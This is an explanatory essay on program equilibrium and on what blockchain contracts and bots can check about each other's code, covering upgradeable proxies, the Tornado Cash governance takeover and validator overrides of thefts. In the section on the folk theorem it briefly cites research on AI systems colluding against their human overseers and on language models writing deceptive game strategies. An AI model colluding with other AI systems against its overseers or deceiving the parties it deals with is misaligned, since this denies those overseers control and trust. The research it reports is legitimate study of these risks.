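# What blockchain bots and contracts that can read each other's code show about machine commitment

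## Commitment, readable programs and how a blockchain runs them

A public blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of it, although the people who run them have no particular reason to trust one another. Some blockchains store programs as well as balances. On Ethereum, the best known of these, such a program is called a smart contract, or just a contract. A contract can hold money. It runs exactly as written whenever someone calls it, and nobody can easily stop it. Anyone can read its machine code, called bytecode, and run it on a private computer to see what it would do. Since about 2017, automated traders known as bots have been reading contracts this way for profit.

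The arrangement lets software make commitments in an unusual way. In game theory, a commitment fixes in advance what an agent will do, so that it cannot change its mind later. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. When a firm promises a refund, its customers have to rely on its reputation or on the courts. A smart contract that already holds the refund money, and pays it out on stated conditions, leaves a stranger with little to check except the code. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have studied, mostly in theory, what programs could achieve by reading one another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) names both smart contracts and AI agents as cases this theory could describe. Blockchains are where people have tried something like this with real money.

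### Why binding oneself can pay

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating and taking counts as defecting. Neither player cares what the other earns. The table shows the payoffs in dollars, with the row player's first.

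| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player a dollar more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who both defect for this reason get $1 each, when they would have got $3 each if both had cooperated.

Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who has promised to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise. Moving in turn does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article recounts David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return if he helps first, so he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. An unconditional commitment to cooperate is even worse, because the other player can then defect and collect $4.

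A conditional commitment works. Suppose Ann can visibly bind herself, before Bob moves, to copy whatever he does. Bob then earns $3 if he cooperates and $1 if he defects, because Ann will do the same. He cooperates, and Ann earns $3 instead of $1. She gains by giving up the option to defect after Bob has cooperated, which would have paid her $4. This works only if Bob believes she has really given up that option.

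Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace the insight to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s and find that conditional commitments are common in ordinary commerce. In a legal contract, each side binds itself on condition that the other does. A shop's pledge to match any competitor's price is also a conditional commitment, and it shows that cooperation between the parties can harm others. When every seller makes that pledge, each seller's best policy is to charge the monopoly price, so customers pay more.

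Conditional commitments can also be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the *text* of the rival's commitment instead of the resulting price, so that every permitted advertisement gives a definite price in response to every other. Computer programs suit this solution because one program can take another's text as input.

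### Programs that take each other's code as input

Tennenholtz (2004) built a theory on that fact in *Program Equilibrium*. He credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the underlying idea that a program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file to read and compare. In Tennenholtz's setting, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer gives every program the text of the others, and the programs output the actions.

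A set of programs is a *program equilibrium* if no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. For two players, let U₁(p₁, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) be the first and second players' expected payoffs when they submit programs p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, q) for every alternative program q. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs.

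The simplest cooperative example is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player earns $3. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot meets defection and earns at most $1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair is stable, and the players cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation at stake.

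Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a stray comment in the code can make two CliqueBots defect against each other, and that a version in C++ will always defect against a version in Python. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an extra space. Two people who can talk first may agree on a text, but two who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, will almost certainly fail to match, and each will get $1. One could add a list of approved texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody then has to decide in advance which ones belong on it.

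Requiring only a partial text match makes accidental mismatches less likely, but a partial match is easy to fake, unlike an exact one. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament of such programs, around 2014, in which many entrants searched the opposing code for particular words as a sign of cooperative intent. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proof and simulation

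Ideally, a player would test the other program's behaviour, and researchers have found two ways to build a program that does this.

A *proof-based* program searches for a mathematical proof about its opponent. The version that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it if the proof system is sound, because it cooperates only with programs that are certain to cooperate back. What two FairBots do when they meet is much less obvious, since each appears to wait for the other. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got it wrong at first.

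In fact they cooperate. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so if P has a proof, then P is true. This is easy to prove from the code. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it. Critch showed that the argument still holds when the programs search only proofs up to a fixed length, as any real program must, provided the limit is high enough. Differences in spacing, comments or programming language no longer prevent cooperation.

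*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines a program that seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of it, given enough room to search, defect against each other. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the logic is the same whichever of the two actions is the good one, so a program that looks for proof of defection ends up finding it. In practice, Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is something like a large neural network.

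A *simulation-based* program runs its opponent to see what it does. If two programs always run each other, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without running its opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates without running its opponent, and every program above it copies that move. With ε at 1 per cent, this takes about 99 nested runs on average. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

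Because this program cooperates blindly with a small probability ε, a player who always defects against it earns $4 with that probability and $1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε dollars on average. Cooperating earns $3, so defecting earns more only if ε exceeds two thirds. Oesterheld (2022) states the same bound for these payoffs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. He also proves that FairBot and the coin-flipping program cooperate with each other, although they work on different principles. CliqueBot cooperates with neither of them.

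Simulation becomes harder with more than two players, because each simulated program then starts several further simulations and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, and prove that without a shared source some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theory cannot be achieved. Both the basic FairBot and the coin-flipping program also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though they could have taken $4 from it by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and offer a variant, PrudentBot, that avoids it by adding a second check.

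### The folk theorem and its cost

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, a *folk theorem*, which depends on each player's floor. A player's floor is the payoff that player can secure even if all the others try to minimize it, which is $1 in the dilemma above. The theorem states that any outcome is the result of some program equilibrium if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently and it gives everyone at least their floor. The construction extends CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program, which plays the agreed outcome if all the texts match and punishes anyone whose text differs.

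"Any outcome" includes some very lopsided ones. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player cooperates all the time and the other only 60 per cent of the time. At the payoffs above, the full-time cooperator averages $1.80 and the other player $3.40. The arrangement is still stable, because if the exploited player deviates, the other is certain to defect and the exploited player earns only $1. The favoured player could cooperate as little as one time in three before the other had any reason to deviate. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing a program that always defects if the other's program always defects too.

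Readable code therefore makes good outcomes possible, but it doesn't determine which outcome the players reach. They still have to bargain, and a player who can publish a demanding program first and commit to it may benefit. More cooperation between programs can also be bad for others. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) varied how much programs could learn about one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma. More transparency led to more cooperation, which they treat as a warning because the two players in their application are AI systems colluding against their human overseers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and the models produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

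Filan wondered why a subject with such obvious uses had not attracted more economists, when software already does so much trading. Oesterheld answered that trading is close to zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss, so traders have good reason to keep their code secret. On a public blockchain they cannot hide all of it, because of how transactions reach the chain.

### One transaction, from signature to block

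Suppose a user wants to exchange some ether, Ethereum's own currency, for another token through an exchange contract. Her wallet software writes a short message containing the contract's address, the input for it (which function to run and with what amounts), the amount of ether she is sending and a serial number. She signs the message with her secret key. The signature shows that the message came from her account, and it becomes invalid if anyone alters the message.

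The message also states what she will pay for the computation. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explains that Ethereum assigns each elementary operation a fixed number of units called *gas*, and the sender names a price per unit. If her exchange uses 150,000 units and she pays 20 billionths of an ether for each, the fee is 0.003 ether. In 2019 the whole fee went to whoever produced the block. Since 2021 the network has destroyed a base portion of it, and the sender adds a tip to have the transaction processed sooner. She also sets a gas limit. If the program is still running when it reaches the limit, the network stops it and undoes its effects, but she still pays for the work done. This limit lets Ethereum allow loops, which Tennenholtz excluded from his language to avoid programs that never finish.

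The wallet sends the signed message to one of the network's computers, which passes it on to others. The message then sits in the *mempool*, the public waiting area for pending transactions, where anyone can see what she is about to do. She is not yet fully committed, because she can still send a replacement with the same serial number and a higher fee, and the network will accept only one of the two.

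Bots watch the mempool. A typical bot consists of a program on its owner's machine, which finds opportunities, and a contract on the blockchain, which carries out the trades. The program can stay private, but the contract's bytecode is public, like any other contract's. When a pending transaction looks interesting, the bot runs it on a private copy of the blockchain. If acting first would be profitable, the bot sends its own transaction with a higher fee to get ahead, which is called *front-running*.

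Next, somebody has to put the waiting transactions in order. In 2019 *miners* did this, and they could include, leave out and arrange transactions as they liked. Since September 2022, *validators* have proposed the blocks, about one every twelve seconds, and they must deposit ether for the right to do so. Most validators let specialists called *builders* fill the block, and go-betweens called *relays* pass the finished block along. Once a validator has proposed the block, the other computers run every transaction in the stated order, check the result and update their copies. Our user's exchange either takes effect completely or fails and changes nothing, though she still pays the fee.

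Traders can make money from the order in which transactions run. Daian and colleagues describe how, on November 15, 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. In a single transaction, a bot bought the token at the market price and sold it to that buyer. Only the trader whose transaction ran first could make this profit, and whoever arranged the block could choose that trader or take the profit themselves. Daian and colleagues called such profits miner extractable value (MEV). They estimated that one easily measured type of trade, in which the bot gained in every asset it traded, had brought in at least $6 million by the time they wrote. Now that the miners are gone, MEV stands for *maximal extractable value*, the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.

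### Three ways of reading code

In Tennenholtz's model, one program reads the opponent's program, decides and acts, and its owner cannot interfere in between. On a blockchain, different parties often do these jobs, and "reading" covers three activities that differ in what they can reveal and in whether they bind anyone.

A contract can check another contract *on-chain*, during a transaction. This comes closest to the theory because the check is part of the commitment itself. The contract's owner cannot skip it when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders can verify in advance that it will happen. But the check has to be small, because every step costs gas and the gas limit is always close. How much one contract can learn about another in practice is a separate question. Often a contract tests only the result, without examining its counterpart. The trading contracts that Daian and colleagues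 describe cancel the whole sequence of trades if any one of them fails.

A bot can *simulate* a transaction off-chain, on its owner's machine, without paying gas. It doesn't need to understand the code, because it simply runs the transaction against the current state of the blockchain and checks who ends up with what, much as Oesterheld's coin-flipping program simulates its opponent. The result holds only for that state. The real transaction can end differently if another one gets in first, or if the code behaves differently under conditions the simulation did not reproduce. The bot's owner has also made no commitment to anyone, since the bot's code is private and the owner can rewrite it at any time.

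Finally, a person or an analysis tool can study a contract *at leisure*, over days or months, using the bytecode or, if the author has published it, the more readable source code. This method corresponds to the proof-based programs because it can in principle establish what a contract will do under all conditions, not just current ones. It is slow, depends on the reader's skill and, like simulation, commits the reader to nothing. It is useful both to depositors deciding whether to trust a contract with their money and to thieves looking for a way to steal it.

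## Whether published code really binds its owner

Someone who reads a contract learns what it will do if nobody changes it. A commitment also requires assurance that nobody will change it, because one side usually acts first and relies on what the code will do later. In the earlier example, if Ann published a program that copies Bob's move but could replace it after he cooperated, the program would give him no more reason to cooperate than a spoken promise would.

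### Fixed code and replaceable code

Nobody can edit the bytecode of an Ethereum contract, but the code itself may give somebody power over what happens. A contract that binds its owner permanently therefore has to leave out several features. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) specifies such a contract. It has no administrator (an account with special rights) and no instruction that deletes it. It does not pass its calls to other code that somebody could replace. Any outside contract an agreement depends on, such as one that supplies prices, stays the same once the agreement has begun.

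Many developers do not want to bind themselves so tightly, because they could never repair a fault. They use a *proxy* instead, a design explained in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025). A proxy is a contract at a fixed address that holds the money and the records of who owns what, but almost none of the rules. When a user calls the proxy, it looks up the address of a second contract and runs that contract's code on the proxy's own money and records. To change the rules, the developer publishes a replacement for the second contract and updates the address stored in the proxy. Users still call the same proxy and their balances are still there, but new rules now govern them, even though nobody has edited any existing contract's bytecode.

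How far an upgradeable contract binds its owner depends on who can change the stored address of its code. Sometimes one secret key is enough, sometimes a set number of keyholders must sign (a *multisig*), and sometimes the holders of a token vote. Some administrators cannot replace the code but can pause the contract, create new tokens or withdraw funds, and any of these powers may be enough to escape a promise.

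### How much money sits behind an administrator

Replaceable code appears rare when every contract counts equally, whether it is an abandoned copy or holds billions of dollars. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined all of the nearly 51 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 and found that 14.2 per cent were proxies. Of these proxies, 32.2 per cent allowed upgrades, which is between 4 and 5 per cent of all contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) puts the share at 3 per cent of 44 million.

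A count by assets gives a quite different result. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), at least 70 of the 500 contracts with the most ether are each controlled by an administrator's key, and these 70 hold about 2.5 million ether. Such keys also control about $200 billion in stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) and other tokens that represent outside assets. The paper values the whole Ethereum economy at over $600 billion. It identified the 70 contracts from public logs that record a change of code, administrator or owner. This test is rough because an owner may have only minor powers or may have given them up, and a contract with an unusual design may leave no such log.

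Most owners who can replace their code have not done so. In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and a similar network, BNB Smart Chain, and only about 10 per cent had ever changed. This low rate is little assurance that a particular contract will stay the same, because an owner has most to gain from changing the rules when a lot of money depends on them. Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents that arose from upgrades and involved more than $400 million. In 14 of them, somebody used the upgrade to insert malicious code, and the losses came to $115 million.

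### A vote on code that then changed

Replacing an administrator's key with a public vote seems to prevent any one person from changing the rules, but voters still need to know what they are approving. In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from, approved a proposal without knowing what it would do. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on upgrades, and each proposal is itself a contract, which the voting system runs if the vote succeeds.

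An attacker submitted a harmless-looking proposal to the Tornado Cash DAO, and token holders approved it. According to the security firm Composable Security, the attacker then used a function hidden in the approved contract to delete it, and put different code at the same address. The voting system ran the new code. Fortune (2023) reports that the attacker created more than a million fake votes, took control of all later decisions and sold about 470,000 TORN. OpenZeppelin (2023), another security firm, estimates that about $750,000 was stolen and $275 million was at risk. The attacker soon proposed to hand control back, and that proposal passed on 26 May, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023).

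Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls the episode a "bait and switch". In Tennenholtz's theory this cannot happen, because the code that runs is the code the other players read. The TORN holders read the code but approved only the address where it was stored, and Ethereum at that time allowed the code at an address to change.

In March 2024, Ethereum's developers restricted the instruction that deletes a contract. It now deletes a contract only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. If it runs later, it sends the contract's ether away but leaves the code in place. Because voters take days to consider a proposal, its author can no longer delete it between the vote and the execution. But a proposal can still call another contract that its author controls, and a proxy can still change its rules while keeping its address. Voters have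 to check every such call and proxy to know what they are approving.

### When the community changes the ledger

A contract with no administrator still depends on the people who run the blockchain. The first large demonstration was The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a fault in its code and took ether worth over $60 million, according to *USCSA* (2025). The code allowed this, but it also kept the stolen ether from leaving for several weeks, and most of the community used that time to agree on new software for the whole network. In July the new software moved the ether, without the attacker's signature, to a contract from which the investors could withdraw it. Some users rejected the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft has not been reversed.

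A rule change that splits a network from its old version in this way is called a *hard fork*. In 2025 validators on Sui, a newer blockchain, took money back from a thief without a comparable split. The thief had taken about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, on 22 May. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, recount how validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. The thief still held valid keys but could not use them to move the frozen money.

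The validators then voted on whether to take the money back. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes an upgrade that let another address send one predetermined transaction from each of the two frozen addresses. Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake, the currency deposited with them, voted yes, and the foundation did not vote its own stake. The money went to a wallet that required signatures from four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and an auditing firm held two keys each.

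Berachain, another young blockchain, is a less clear case of reversal. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a fault in the exchange system Balancer and in copies of it on several chains. Berachain's validators halted the network for everyone while developers prepared a fork to recover users' funds (The Block, 2025, *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork*). A cooperative hacker eventually returned $12.8 million (Miller, 2025, *Berachain Foundation Recovers $12.8 Million After Security Exploit*), so the halt seems to have allowed time for the return rather than reversed the theft by itself. The validators of Cronos went further in August 2026, discarding 11,000 blocks, nearly two hours of everyone's transactions, to undo a $74 million theft (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*).

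The exchange Bybit (2025) examined 166 blockchains and found that 16 already had code for freezing funds. Elem and Talmon, citing the same study, add that another 19 could introduce it with fairly small changes. They also report that one of the 16, VeChain, objected to the description because its validators enforce a blocklist that the community had authorized by vote. That difference matters for who holds the power, but the effect is the same for someone whose money is on the list.

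A small council can override accounts across the whole Arbitrum network. Arbitrum processes transactions separately from Ethereum but relies on contracts there, including the Inbox, which passes messages into Arbitrum. In April 2026, part of the money from a large theft reached Arbitrum. According to its *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), Arbitrum's Security Council replaced the Inbox's code, froze 30,766 ether held by the thief and restored the old code, all in one step. Comparing the Inbox's code before and after would have shown no difference. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that the temporary code could impersonate a transaction's sender without the sender's signature.

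The council used the same method in October, after thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The council could freeze the funds on its own, but releasing them requires a public vote, which Binance expected to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by early December enough token holders had voted for the result to count.

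### Does an override void the commitment?

One can argue that published code is not, by definition, a commitment if its owner keeps an emergency key, because the owner can still change their mind, whatever they intend now. Elem and Talmon accept part of this argument. They think an override has a drawback even if nobody ever uses it, because its existence changes whom users have to trust.

The key can also be stolen or misused. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 attacks on bridges, the systems that move tokens between blockchains. In ten of them, someone stole an administrator's key or an insider misused it, causing $176 million in losses. In eleven more, attackers obtained enough signers' keys to approve a withdrawal, causing losses of about $1.1 billion. Owners also use their powers for purposes other than stopping theft. In January 2026 Tether,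 which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to Elem and Talmon.

The argument for overrides is that code often fails to do what its developers and users intended. Balancer's developers gave themselves the power to pause some of its pools for a fixed period, so that the pools would eventually become immutable. When Balancer was exploited, Elem and Talmon report, the attack succeeded in older pools where that period had expired, while the team limited the loss in newer pools, which it could still pause. Similarly, after the Binance theft, the issuers of two stablecoins froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes, but about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin had no issuer who could freeze it, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

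Elem and Talmon try to put both arguments into one formula. For an emergency arrangement m and possible incidents h,

expected cost(m) = C(m) + Σ Pr(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)].

In the formula, C is the standing cost of lost trust, T is the time needed to stop an incident, D is the damage per unit of time, and B is the one-off disruption to everyone else. In 52 well-documented interventions, people who held keys directly typically stopped an incident in about 30 minutes, while councils took 60 to 90 minutes and public votes took days or weeks. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a theft that drains $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $3 million with a keyholder who needs 30 minutes and $7.5 million with a council that needs 75 minutes. If both cause the same disruption, the council is better only if users' greater trust in it is worth at least $4.5 million. Elem and Talmon warn that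 nobody can estimate such values with much confidence. The formula also overstates the benefit of every kind of override, because some thefts finish within a single transaction, before anyone can stop them.

A mandatory delay lets a contract's owner keep some power to change the rules without keeping all of it. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes that a contract should force its administrator to announce a change and wait before making it, so that users who dislike the change can sell or withdraw first. With a seven-day wait, for example, the owner no longer promises that the rules will never change, only that they will not change for the next seven days, and this promise renews every day. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* adds a stronger protection, under which changes apply only to new agreements and existing ones keep their original terms.

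A delay on everything would be dangerous, because a repair would have to wait while thieves studied the announcement. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore recommend separating the keys that can stop a bridge from those that can move its assets. They combine the stop with a limit on withdrawals. If C₀ can leave at once, the allowance refills at rate r, and defenders need time Δ to stop the bridge, then

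loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ},

where V is everything at risk. With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, a thief gets at most $1.04 million. The limit restrains a dishonest owner just as well, provided the owner cannot lift it without waiting too. A power to stop also has a cost, because an owner who can pause withdrawals during the notice period can trap the people whom the notice was supposed to protect.

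The argument for delays is persuasive where users can leave before a change takes effect. A two-day notice period binds the owner completely for a trade that takes seconds, unless an announced change is about to take effect. It protects a depositor whose money is locked for a year much less. For that depositor, the commitment is credible only if the code is fixed or existing agreements are guaranteed to keep their terms.

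On some chains validators can override a contract, but its owner cannot order them to. In the 2025 cases, validators acted against thieves and did not release an owner from an unwelcome promise. So fixed code still binds its owner on these chains, although the other party has to accept that validators may override a sufficiently large and unpopular outcome.

### What to check besides the code

The code shown for a contract is not always the code that runs. Most people look contracts up on websites called block explorers. Wang and colleagues found that the main explorers for Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain failed to recognize 64,273 of 83,085 contracts whose code had changed. The explorers showed the wrong code for another 319. In one of these, a programmer had written in a comment that the contract filled in the standard address field only so that the explorer would pick it up, and that the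 real rules were elsewhere.

The reader then has to find out who can change the rules and how many independent people that takes. The Ronin bridge's contract released money on five signatures out of nine, and Ahmadvand and colleagues describe how an attacker obtained five keys. At another bridge, Multichain, one party controlled the whole signing system. *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners* (2023) concludes that sharing a key among several signers reduces the risk without removing it. Control by vote is also weak if few people vote, and DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025* reports that the number of voters fell that year in the major organizations that govern themselves this way.

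A delay before a change takes effect protects users only if no other key can bypass it, users can withdraw while it runs, and someone is watching for announcements. Ahmadvand and colleagues could establish the timing of seven thefts that followed a privileged change, such as a new owner or new signers. In four of them, the money left within an hour of the change, too fast for an alert alone to help.

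Settings and outside connections can matter more than the code. The money that Arbitrum froze in April came from KelpDAO, whose bridge lost $292 million even though auditors had repeatedly examined the code it used. One of the bridge's connections accepted any message approved by a single outside verifier, which the attacker deceived. Anyone could have seen this setting on the blockchain beforehand. Ahmadvand and colleagues studied 29 bridge attacks in which the code had worked as written but the arrangements around it had failed. Public data showed the weakness before the attack in 21 cases, while in the other eight it lay off the chain and could not have been found by reading the blockchain.

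## What one contract can check about another, and the threats theory predicts

Program equilibrium on a blockchain requires a contract to check the other contract's code itself, during a transaction. Ethereum allows a crude form of this check. A contract can confirm that another contract's code is identical to code its author already knows, but it has no general way to determine what unfamiliar code will do.

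### What a contract can look up

The simplest thing one contract can check about another is its address. An author can write a list of approved addresses into a contract, which will then deal with no others. This works if the author has studied the contracts at those addresses, but an address alone reveals nothing about the code stored there.

A contract can also look up whether an address holds any code, and how much. According to a specification on Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the site where developers post planned changes, contracts that follow two common token standards rely on this lookup to check whether they are sending a token to another contract. The check doesn't require any information about what that contract does.

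Johnson and Bylica (2018) proposed a more informative instruction, which now appears in Ethereum's official list, *Opcodes for the EVM*. It returns a *fingerprint* of another contract's bytecode, a number of fixed length computed from the whole code. For practical purposes, no two different codes share a fingerprint. Previously a contract had to copy all of another's code to examine it, which costs a lot of gas if the code is long. Johnson and Bylica intended the fingerprint to let a contract accept only certain known versions of another contract, or to let somebody analyse a piece of code once and then approve every contract with the same fingerprint. Both uses require somebody to draw up a list of approved programs in advance, an objection Barasz and colleagues raised to CliqueBot.

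Finally, a contract can call another one and use the result, for example to get a price or a balance. Ethereum has a read-only form of call for this purpose. Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a cheaper network that relies on Ethereum. Read-only calls accounted for 22.4 per cent of the gas that contracts used to make calls on Ethereum, and 66.8 per cent on Base. Many of the calls on Base probably came from bots looking for profitable trades. So contracts query one another often, but they mostly get information about the current state, such as a price, which is no evidence of what the other contract will do later.

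### Why contracts match code instead of judging it

A contract that could judge behaviour would be much more useful than one that matches fingerprints, because it could cooperate with any cooperative program, however it was written. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) identifies the obstacle as Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. The theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

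No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will cooperate. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

The theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, whereas the gas limit eventually stops every Ethereum program. Running a contract can therefore show what it does with one particular input in one particular state. But a single input on Ethereum can be any of about 10⁷⁷ numbers, and a checking contract would have to cover them all, in every possible state, within the gas limit of one transaction. The theorem also allows methods that work for some programs and give no answer for others, as when FairBot finds no proof and defects. But a search for proofs would also use gas, and far more than checking a fingerprint.

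Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that a contract can make demands on other contracts without analyzing what their code does. It can require the other player to deploy one exact contract and check this by comparing fingerprints. A contract can also look up its own fingerprint, so it could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, as CliqueBot does, but with money at stake.

It would also be as fragile as CliqueBot. *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (2023) collected the code of every contract successfully created on Ethereum up to January 2022. The 48.3 million contracts had only about half a million distinct codes between them, or nearly a hundred contracts per code on average, which makes approved lists practical. But removing metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies the instructions, reduced the number of distinct codes by 29 per cent. Differences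 in metadata have no effect on what a contract does, but any of them would have made a fingerprint check fail.

A fingerprint check can also pass when it should fail, because two contracts with the same bytecode can hold different settings in their records, such as different owners. Proxies are the extreme case, because almost all of their rules are in a second contract. The unsigned reference page *Opcode Summary* warns that anyone who inspects a proxy's code sees only the shell. Two proxies with the same fingerprint can therefore follow opposite rules, and either can change its rules without changing its fingerprint. To fully bind both sides, a check would also have to cover the settings and every replaceable part.

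### How often contracts check code

The available counts do not establish how often contracts match fingerprints. *Ethereum Bytecode and Code Chunk Analysis* examined about 100,000 blocks, starting in September 2022. In an average block, 46.6 per cent of the contracts in use contained an instruction that measures or copies code. Instructions that measure code appeared in 40.7 per cent of contracts, and instructions that copy it appeared in 10.6 per cent. These figures include contracts that handle only their own code, and they leave out the fingerprint instruction. They are consistent with contracts often checking whether an address has code but seldom examining what the code is.

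Ethereum's developers have considered removing contracts' ability to read one another's code. One principle of EOF, a new contract format they proposed, was that contracts could no longer inspect code. In the discussion *EOF proposal*, one participant imagined translating old contracts into the new format. A translated contract would behave as before, but its bytecode would differ, so every check on its old fingerprint would fail. A later variant, described in *EOF "Option D" Summary*, would have allowed inspection again. The original proposal suggests that the developers did not regard code inspection as a foundation of commitment.

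### Contracts that answer other contracts

In theory, even a crude check is enough for one contract to make threats against another. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this by representing a game as a tree. At each branching point, one player picks a branch, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. In the model, a player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own later branches, and the other players can then predict that player's moves from the branches that are left.

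Landis and Schwartzbach give an example. Bob has a coin and can keep it or give it to Ann. Ann can then do nothing, or set off a catastrophe that ruins them both. If Ann merely threatens catastrophe, Bob keeps the coin, because he knows that carrying out the threat would hurt her too. If she first deploys a contract that automatically sets off the catastrophe unless she gets the coin, her threat becomes credible and Bob gives her the coin.

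If Bob can deploy contracts too, whoever commits first gets the coin. If Bob goes first, he can bind himself to keep the coin whatever Ann does. Ann then has no use for her threat, because it could only destroy her. If Ann goes first and expects Bob to try this, she can deploy a contract that sets off the catastrophe unless he deploys one that gives her the coin.

With one contract, the model reproduces a game that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934, in which a dominant firm commits to its plan and its rival responds. With two contracts, the leader commits to a response for each plan the follower might adopt, which is called a *reverse Stackelberg* game. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that having the first turn to commit never hurts a player, because the player can always choose a contract that does nothing.

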